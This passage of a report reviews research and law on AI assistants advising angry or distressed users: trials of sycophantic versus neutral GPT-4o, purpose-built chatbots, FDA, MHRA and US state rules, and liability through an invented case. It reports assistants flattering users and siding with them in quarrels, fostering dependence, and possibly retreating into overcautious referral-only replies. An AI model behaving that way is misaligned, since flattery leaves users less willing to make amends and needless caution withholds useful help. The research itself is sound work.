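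These experiments included no neutral reply, so we can't tell whether the gap between the groups arose because agreement makes people more stubborn, because disapproval makes them more contrite, or both.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral AI for comparison. They had GPT-4o answer without instructions to take a side, then used it again to remove affirming language from the answers. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeable version did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one conversation with the neutral version.

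This suggests that part of the earlier effect came from disapproval, but it doesn't settle the matter, because blaming the other person is a different outcome from feeling in the right or being willing to apologise. People in the earlier experiments also often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral AI may be mildly agreeable in practice. The safest conclusion is that angry users are readier to make amends after a reply that questions their conduct than after one that approves of it. It is still uncertain whether an approving reply is worse than a neutral one.

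Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Three groups each used an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o for 12 conversations per person, and a fourth group had none. The conversations were about situations where the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship. By the end, people with the agreeable AI were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20). They spent as much time with others as before, so they probably found that time less satisfying. Much of the difference in satisfaction was statistically associated with a narrowing gap between how well they felt understood by the AI and by other people.

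The agreeable AI also made people feel better after each session and more inclined to act on its advice, but it did not improve how they felt in general more than the other versions did. When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because they felt it understood them.

Neither team measured anger as a main outcome, so these experiments can't show whether an assistant that endorses an accusation keeps someone angry, as research on reappraisal and rumination would predict, or calms them by making them feel heard.

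### Purpose-built chatbots over weeks

Trials of purpose-built chatbots have run longer and usually have proper control groups. Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, reviewed 31 randomised trials involving mostly people aged 15 to 39. The chatbots reduced stress by 0.41 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.31 to 0.50), depression by 0.43 and anxiety by 0.37.

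The figure for stress comes from six trials whose results agreed closely. One was much larger than the rest and measured stress with a single question, and without it the effect would be 0.56. The choice of comparison group matters more, because the chatbots' advantage in overall distress was not significant when the control group had an active treatment. Some of the benefit may therefore come from doing anything structured. In 17 of the trials, more than a fifth of the people given a chatbot dropped out.

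These results don't apply to ChatGPT or Claude. Feng and colleagues included only chatbots designed to relieve distress or improve health behaviour. Eighteen of the 31 followed fixed rules, ten selected from prepared answers, and only three generated new text. The review gives no pooled result for anger.

The best evidence that one conversation with a generative chatbot can have a lasting effect concerns breakups. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, randomly assigned 254 adults either to a survey alone or to the survey and a session of about 20 minutes with a chatbot called overit. The chatbot runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and goes through four phases:

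1. It asks what happened and how the person feels.
2. It looks for a painful belief, such as "I'm not good enough", and goes through the evidence for and against it. It cannot leave this phase until it has found such a belief.
3. It asks "what if" questions that suggest other explanations.
4. It helps the person to put any change of view into words and ends the session.

A second copy of the model checks progress in the background. The researchers separated the two jobs because a model that has to both comfort and challenge someone tends only to comfort them.

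After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. After about a month, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points, and the difference had shrunk to 0.26 standard deviations. Since the control group had largely caught up, the chatbot seems mainly to have sped up a recovery that was already under way.

The benefit is worth having, but the size of the early effect should be treated with caution. A third of the participants did not complete the one-week survey. The control group installed an app that gave them no help, which may have disappointed them. Participants' breakups were on average almost 18 months old, so the trial provides little evidence about people whose partner has just left, when anger is likely to be strongest.

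Longer trials have tested repeated use. Psych News Alert's *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks with an AI platform called Kai, to face-to-face group therapy or to a waiting list. The Kai group improved modestly more than both other groups in anxiety, life satisfaction and well-being, and the differences remained three months later. Outperforming group therapy is much harder than outperforming a waiting list.

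By contrast, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) had no control group. It reports on 125 adults who tried a purpose-built chatbot for two weeks. Their depression and anxiety each improved by 0.32 standard deviations. Participants earned up to $50 a week for using the chatbot, and the researchers worked for the company developing it, so the results support little beyond running a trial.

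### General-purpose assistants over weeks

In a 28-day trial, *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared Nancy, a chatbot designed for counselling, with the general-purpose assistant ChatGPT, psychoeducation and a waiting list. Nancy reduced depression and anxiety more than any of the alternatives. This is direct evidence against treating the two kinds of chatbot as interchangeable, but the result doesn't show whether ChatGPT did better than the waiting list.

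*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes a randomised trial in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Use was associated with less loneliness, but also with less contact with other people and more dependence on the chatbot, particularly among the heaviest users. All the participants used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how their loneliness would have changed without it. Heavy users may also have differed from the other participants from the start.

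In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted a model either to seek a relationship with its users or to avoid one. The relationship-seeking version improved people's mood slightly during conversations, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this advantage faded as the sessions went on. After a month, it had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

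People can follow an assistant's advice without benefiting from it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships, but gained no well-being from doing so. The quality of advice about a quarrel therefore matters, because many users will probably act on it.

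### What nobody has measured

The main experiments are hard to combine because they differ in almost every respect that matters for anger.

| Study | System | Comparison | Main outcomes | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | General-purpose (My AI) | Typing in a document | Anger and other negative feelings | After each session |
| Li and Shih | Instructed GPT-4o | Other versions of the same chat | Anger, perceived success | Right after the chat |
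| Ibrahim and colleagues | Instructed GPT-4o | Neutral and challenging versions, no AI | Advice-seeking, social satisfaction | Three weeks |
| Menzel and colleagues | Purpose-built | Survey only | Breakup distress | About a month |
| Zhu and colleagues | Purpose-built and ChatGPT | Psychoeducation, waiting list | Depression, anxiety | 28 days |
| Psych News Alert on Kai | Purpose-built | Group therapy, waiting list | Anxiety, well-being | Three months after treatment |

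The two studies of anger measured it only until the conversation ended, and the studies that continued for weeks concerned other problems. Bjureberg and colleagues tested online courses for anger and followed people for three months, but the courses used written material and therapists, not an AI. There is therefore no good estimate of how much an ordinary assistant reduces anger an hour later, or of how using one for a month affects someone's temper.

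The most useful missing experiment would compare four groups of people who are angry at the time. The first group would use an ordinary assistant in their usual app, with no special instructions. The second would use an assistant instructed to validate their feelings, calm them and then help them reappraise the situation. The third would spend the same time on something unrelated, and the fourth would do a breathing exercise without AI. The researchers would measure anger again after half an hour, after the next contact with the person they were angry with, and after a month. They would also ask a partner or colleague of each participant what they had noticed, because self-reports and observers disagreed sharply in the studies of calming activities.

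Such an experiment would need nearly 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as that of validation in Li and Shih's study. With the same chance of detection, 100 people per group would be enough for an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which is about what digital programmes for calming down achieve.

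## Who is accountable when self-help advice is wrong

An assistant can't lose a licence or pay damages, so anyone harmed by its advice has to seek redress from the company behind it. Regulators decide in advance which products the company must test and what it may claim about them, and courts can order it to pay compensation after someone is harmed. Neither helps much when someone gets bad advice about everyday anger, because most of the rules concern products sold as treatment and most of the lawsuits concern deaths or severe crises.

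### Medical devices and wellness products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. It does not intend to examine general wellness products, which are low-risk products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the difference depends mainly on what the maker claims. The same breathing exercise app could therefore count as a wellness product if its maker promises to promote relaxation or manage stress, but as a medical device if the maker promises to help treat an anxiety disorder.

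The FDA doesn't mention anger in its examples. An app that promised to treat intermittent explosive disorder would almost certainly be making a medical claim, but one that promised calmer arguments at home probably would not. The FDA also warns that a product can be in the wellness category without anyone having shown it to be safe or effective.

The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for the agency's advisers, explains that a product's design or distribution can show what a company intends, so the company can't settle the matter by wording alone. But the FDA does not enforce its rules on every device. For example, it does not enforce them on software that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety rises. An assistant that suggests slow breathing to an annoyed office worker looks at least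 as harmless.

The FDA has so far authorised no generative AI for mental health. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026) found none among the 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list in September 2026. Moen writes for the maker of a self-help app, but MedTech Dive also reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate such devices. Its discussion paper suggests judging risk by how strongly the software steers people towards an action and how much harm a wrong output could do. A list of calming tips would rank low, and advice to confront a manager somewhat higher. The paper also places the duty to evaluate a device on the company that makes the finished product, even if another company built the underlying model. A start-up selling an anger treatment that runs on Claude would therefore have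 to test it, rather than Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The law firm Covington says in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's paper leaves open which functions count as devices, and that formal policy may be months or years away. The FDA's wellness guidance doesn't fill the gap because it does not specifically address AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*.

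In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) asks whether software has a medical purpose and whether it does enough to count as a device. The MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* lists digital CBT and an "AI therapist" among its examples of treatment. To have a medical purpose, a product must also address symptoms at a level that a clinician would consider relevant, but its maker doesn't have to name a diagnosis. An app for "worrying" can qualify if its marketing implies that people with an anxiety disorder could use it.

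The UK test is also slightly harder for a general-purpose assistant to avoid. The MHRA starts from the maker's stated purpose, but says that regulators can check it against how typical users understand and use the product. A developer that never mentions mental health can argue that its assistant has no medical purpose. That argument weakens if a third of British adults have used AI for emotional purposes, as the AI Security Institute's survey found. The MHRA does not appear to have applied this test to any of the large assistants, and the second phase of its project on these technologies runs until autumn 2028.

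### US state laws on AI therapy

No federal statute covers AI therapy, so states have written their own laws. Illinois went first with a strict law. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy broadly enough to include services that "improve" a person's mental or behavioural health, a definition that on its own might cover a chatbot that helps a man control his temper. But the Act exempts self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and don't purport to be therapy.

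The developer of a general-purpose assistant would surely rely on that exemption. It fits a web page of tips more naturally than a reply about one user's quarrel with his brother. The state's regulator, IDFPR, describes the Act more broadly than its text requires. Its *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) says the Act prohibits anyone from using AI for therapeutic decision-making.

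Under the Act, a licensed therapist may not let an AI communicate therapeutically with clients, which the Act defines to include offering them reassurance or empathy. Oddly, an assistant with no therapist involved can probably comfort the same person, provided that its maker does not present it as therapy.

The other laws differ in what they prohibit and whether users can enforce them. The details below come from Moen (2026), *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots*, which covers laws up to 25 October 2026.

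| State | What the law targets | Maximum penalty per violation | Can a user sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offering AI therapy without a licensed professional | $10,000 | No |
| Nevada | AI that its provider presents as a therapist or doctor, or programs specifically to provide mental health care | $15,000 | No |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots that hide that they are AI, or whose makers sell what users type | $2,500 | No |
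| Tennessee | Advertising an AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 | Yes |

Rhode Island and Vermont passed laws similar to Illinois's in June 2026. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado and Maine, but its title overstates what some of these laws do. Tennessee's law, which it counts as a ban, restricts only advertising, so an assistant there can give the same advice as before as long as nobody advertises it as a qualified professional.

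California nearly joined them with SB 903, which would have banned companies from advertising chatbots as therapy (Ibarra, *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice*, 2026), but the governor vetoed the bill (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026). More laws are still likely, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures that year.

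None of these laws requires advice to be accurate. A company in Illinois could be fined for letting an unlicensed chatbot deliver sound CBT for anger, but a company whose assistant recommends hitting a punching bag breaks no rule if it markets the assistant as a general helper. There is some sense in this, because inspectors can check an advertising claim much more easily than millions of private conversations.

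### Companion chatbots, consumer protection and professional advice

A larger group of state laws covers companion chatbots, which talk to users as a friend or partner would. Moen counts twelve such laws in eleven states, starting with New York and California. They require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California's law also lets people injured by a violation sue. Some of the laws define companion chatbots broadly enough that they might cover a general-purpose assistant, particularly one that remembers earlier chats. But the laws govern emergencies and disclosure, so they don't affect a tip about anger.

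Consumer protection law is more flexible because it applies to any business that misleads its customers. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) completed a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's work. The company paid $193,000 and had to tell past subscribers about the case. The FTC could use the same reasoning against a company that advertised an "AI anger therapist" without evidence. It would have a weaker case against a company that promised only a helpful assistant and warned that the assistant makes mistakes.

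States have begun to sue OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. No court had ruled on any of these suits by late October.

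Professional bodies can warn people but have no power over developers. In November 2025, the American Psychological Association published a health advisory warning that chatbots and wellness apps lack the evidence and regulation needed to keep users safe, and advising people not to use them in place of a qualified professional. The Association can discipline its own members for unethical conduct, so a psychologist who sent an angry client home with nothing but a chatbot might have to explain that decision, but the chatbot's developer would not have to answer to the Association.

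### What developers' terms promise

Developers' rules also treat medical advice and everyday self-help differently. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies barred people from using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without involving a licensed professional. Anthropic's September 2025 policy required businesses that use Claude for therapy or mental health advice to have a qualified professional review its output, but exempted wellness advice, such as advice on stress. Advice about an argument at work could easily fall under that exemption.

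These policies mainly bind the people and businesses that use a model. The terms for ordinary users tell them not to rely on the output. OpenAI's terms, for example, warn that output may be inaccurate and is no substitute for professional advice. In the US, they have also capped the company's liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater.

Developers do most of the checking themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies. That work focused on psychosis, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot, which makes sense because these are the most dangerous cases. No regulator requires a developer to test whether its assistant recommends venting, or to publish the results of any such test.

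### A man who lets his anger out

An invented case illustrates a claim for compensation. Tom works in a US warehouse, and his manager has given his overtime to somebody else. He asks an AI assistant what to do with his anger. It replies, "Don't bottle it up. Go in there, tell him exactly what you think and let it all out." Tom shouts at the manager for five minutes, and the manager fires him. Tom sues the assistant's developer for his lost wages and for the humiliation.

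To win a negligence claim, a user has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused their loss, and that the law recognises the loss as an injury.

The developer knows that people act on what its assistant tells them, which helps Tom argue that it owed him a duty of care. But American courts are reluctant to make anyone who gives out information responsible for everybody who uses it. In the leading case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when choosing which wild mushrooms to eat, and both became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that Putnam, the publisher, had no duty to investigate whether the book was accurate. The judges worried that such a duty would discourage people from publishing ideas.

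Tom can argue that his case differs from the one against Putnam, a publisher that had neither written nor edited the book. The developer trained the model that wrote the reply, and the reply was about Tom's own situation. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) gives him some support. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling to a family funeral. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had misled him through negligence, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

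*Moffatt* makes it hard for a company to blame its chatbot, but it establishes little else. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The wrong answer was about Air Canada's own refund rules, which a customer is entitled to expect the airline to know, whereas advice about a quarrel with a manager is much more like a chapter in a self-help book.

To prove breach, Tom must also show that a reasonably careful developer would have prevented the reply. One bad sentence does not prove that, since even the best models still get a few psychological myths wrong. He would have a stronger case with evidence that the developer knew its assistant often recommended venting and did nothing about it. Without a published count of such replies, he would probably need the company's internal tests. The developer would reply that no industry standard exists, and that it is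 sometimes good advice to tell someone what you think.

Tom would have to show that the reply led him to shout at his manager, but he was furious before he opened the app, and people shout at managers without consulting anyone. His best evidence is the chat log. If he had written "I'm thinking of just going home", the log would be evidence that the reply changed his mind. If he had written "I'm about to go in there", it would help the developer. Experiments on agreeable chatbots show that a reply can make people less willing to make amends, but an average from 800 other people can't show whether the reply influenced Tom. The developer would also argue that Tom chose to shout and that the manager chose to fire him. Many states would reduce any damages to reflect Tom's share of the blame.

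The claim most clearly fails on injury. Tom lost money and felt humiliated, but he suffered no physical injury or property damage. American courts generally do not award damages for purely financial loss caused by a stranger's carelessness, and they seldom award them for distress alone. English courts are similarly strict and normally require a recognised psychiatric illness before compensating mental harm. Tom would probably get nothing even if he proved everything else.

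If an assistant told a user to punch a wall and he broke his hand, a court would be more likely to find that the developer owed him a duty, because he had a physical injury. But he would have to explain why an adult needed a warning that punching a wall could hurt him. If the developer had advertised its assistant as a qualified anger therapist, a user could rely on Tennessee's law or on ordinary consumer protection law, where the false claim matters more than the quality of the advice. In Illinois the company might also have to pay a penalty for offering unlicensed therapy, but the money would go to the state rather than the user.

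### Is the advice a product?

Tom could try product liability instead. A manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful, so he would not have to prove breach. But he would have to show that the assistant is a product and that its advice was a defect.

The *Winter* court rejected this argument too. It held that product liability covers physical things, not the ideas in a book. It accepted that aeronautical charts can be products, because pilots use them as tools, but compared the mushroom guide to a book on how to use a compass. The judges also remarked that software which fails to do what its designers intended might be a product. An AI assistant resembles both the software and the mushroom guide, because it is software that gives advice.

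Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion chatbot app Character.AI, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), which draws on the court record, the judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

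Tom's complaint is about one sentence, so it falls on the wrong side of that line. He could recast it as a complaint about design by arguing that the developer's training made the assistant side with angry users. This claim would be stronger because it concerns how the system works in general. But he lost only wages, and product liability normally requires physical injury or property damage.

### Free speech, Section 230 and disclaimers

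Even a claimant with a serious injury would face several defences. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all of Garcia's claims. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties settled before any court decided the question on full evidence. If judges later treat chatbot output as speech, rules about what an assistant may advise will be harder to defend than rules against false advertising, which the First Amendment does not protect.

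Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US statute from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It protects a search engine that links to a page advising angry people to break plates. It is harder to apply to an assistant, because the developer's own model writes the reply. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have said that it does not cover generative AI. A developer might have a better argument when its assistant only quotes a web page. Section 230 was not among the main defences that the judge recorded in Garcia's case.

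Disclaimers help developers more, especially when the loss is small. In 2025 a Georgia court dismissed the radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim over false statements ChatGPT had made about him. The judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that its output could be wrong, but the journalist who received the output had also realised it was false. A developer could use similar warnings to argue that Tom should not have relied on the reply.

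A warning that an assistant "can make mistakes" is a poor safeguard against bad advice about anger. It brings to mind factual errors such as wrong dates and invented references, and users often don't notice when a reply has simply taken their side in a quarrel. The law also limits what a company can disclaim. In the UK, for instance, a business can't use its consumer terms to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

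### What the lawsuits have produced so far

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026, according to Moen. Garcia's case came closest to a trial, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and she dropped the claim for good in October. Other families had joined a settlement with the same defendants, described in one court filing as global. The terms are not on the court's public record. On 12 October, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court-supervised reorganisation. Anyone with a new claim against the company will probably have to compete with its other creditors.

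Newer suits involve general-purpose assistants and deal more directly with advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* describes a claim that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment, and that this led to a crisis. If the claim succeeds, therapist licensing rules could affect developers who have never called their product a therapist. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who says wrong medical advice made him delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, over mental health harms and the death of a 15-year-old.

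These are all allegations, and every plaintiff describes a severe injury. A lawyer would have little reason to take Tom's case, which is weaker and worth less. Courts are therefore likely to develop rules for crises long before they hear a case about advice to punch a pillow.

### The new EU directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, while American courts are still arguing over whether it is one. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A model released in November 2026 falls under the older rules, though a substantial later change could bring it under the new ones.

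The directive also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. This could include diagnosed depression, but would not include brief anger or embarrassment. Someone harmed must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also ease the burden of proof where technical complexity makes proving the case excessively difficult. Companies can't use their terms of use to escape liability.

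Tom would still lose. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, and his humiliation is not a medical condition. If he had developed diagnosed depression after losing his job, he would have an arguable claim, though it would be hard to prove that the assistant caused it.

A less obvious obstacle is that the directive treats software, but not information, as a product. In an older ruling, from 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian *Kronen Zeitung* had advised readers with aching joints to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when its columnist meant minutes, and a reader had a toxic skin reaction. A developer will argue that the same reasoning covers bad advice from an assistant. The claimant can answer that the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas the assistant's software produces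 its advice. I think the claimant has the stronger argument, but no court has yet decided the question.

### A therapist, an author, a search engine and an assistant

The advice to "let your anger out" has different consequences depending on who gives it. The table outlines the situation in the US.

| Source of the advice | Can the user sue? | Who can discipline the source? | Who can force a correction? |
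|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | Yes, for malpractice | A licensing board, which can suspend or revoke a licence | The board, for example by ordering training or supervision |
| Self-help author | Yes, but seldom with success | Nobody, since authors need no licence | Usually nobody, though regulators can stop false advertising |
| Search engine | Section 230 blocks most claims over other people's pages | No professional body | Usually nobody |
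| Developer of an assistant | Yes, but no court had found one liable for an injury by late October 2026 | No professional body, though states can penalise certain claims | Regulators, if they win or settle a case |

A therapist is the most accountable of the four. Even a client who lost no money can complain to the licensing board, and the board can ask another therapist whether the advice met professional standards. But this protection is incomplete because therapy is private, many clients never complain, and a therapist who recommends punching cushions can find self-help books that recommend it too.

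Self-help writers have great freedom in the advice they publish. The FTC pursued Kevin Trudeau for misrepresenting his weight-loss book in television advertisements, and a court ordered him to pay more than $37 million. Publishing bad dietary advice would not have been enough for a case against him.

Legally, an assistant resembles the author, but people use it more like a therapist. It asks questions, answers each person individually and may remember what they said last month. Its developer can also correct bad advice in every later conversation with a single update, whereas nobody can recall the thousands of copies of *Facing the Fire* that still tell readers to picture someone's face on a punching bag.

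Search engines are also becoming more like assistants. A list of links gives the user other people's advice, but an AI summary at the top of the page is the company's own text, so Section 230 may not protect it in the same way.

### Should the duties be stricter?

The best argument for stricter duties is that users can't protect themselves. They can't see how often an assistant gives the same bad advice to others, and they often tell nobody that they have asked. Developers can run thousands of test conversations before release, so they can find and fix errors far more easily than users can. Small harms also add up when millions of people ask for advice. Moffatt's award of 650 dollars suggests that no single user has much reason to sue over such a harm, so private lawsuits will not give developers much reason to prevent it.

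Opponents of stricter rules argue first that the rules could limit access to help. According to the FDA's briefing, 57.8 million American adults have a diagnosed mental illness, and many do not get consistent treatment. Many more people are merely angry or upset and would never see a therapist about it. A free assistant that suggests slow breathing may be the only help they look for. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents the companies that would have to pay for compliance, but the risks it describes are real.

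Liability could also make assistants too cautious. If developers could owe damages for any wrong tip, their safest option would be to have assistants only recommend a professional. Assistants already add that recommendation to most replies about health. An angry person who gets nothing else misses out on advice such as a breathing exercise and is no better protected.

There is also little evidence of harm, and heavily punishing a developer for advice that mostly does nothing, such as hitting a pillow, would be strange. But the evidence is limited partly because the present rules don't require anyone to collect it. Limited evidence is a good reason to avoid large damages, but it doesn't justify leaving testing optional.

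Requiring developers to test their assistants' advice on anger, publish how often it contradicts the trials, and fix recurring errors would meet most of these objections. Developers would not owe compensation for each bad reply, so they would have less reason to make their assistants refuse to answer. Utah's law on mental health chatbots already has a similar arrangement, which gives a company that files a safety policy with the state a defence if the state later takes action against it.

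Such a duty would also have drawbacks. Someone would have to decide which answers are correct, and a regulator could get this wrong or fail to keep up with new trials. The tests would be a greater burden for small developers than for OpenAI or Google. The rule should therefore cover only advice on which the research is reasonably clear. An assistant would fail if it told furious people to hit a pillow while picturing their boss, but not if it suggested a walk.
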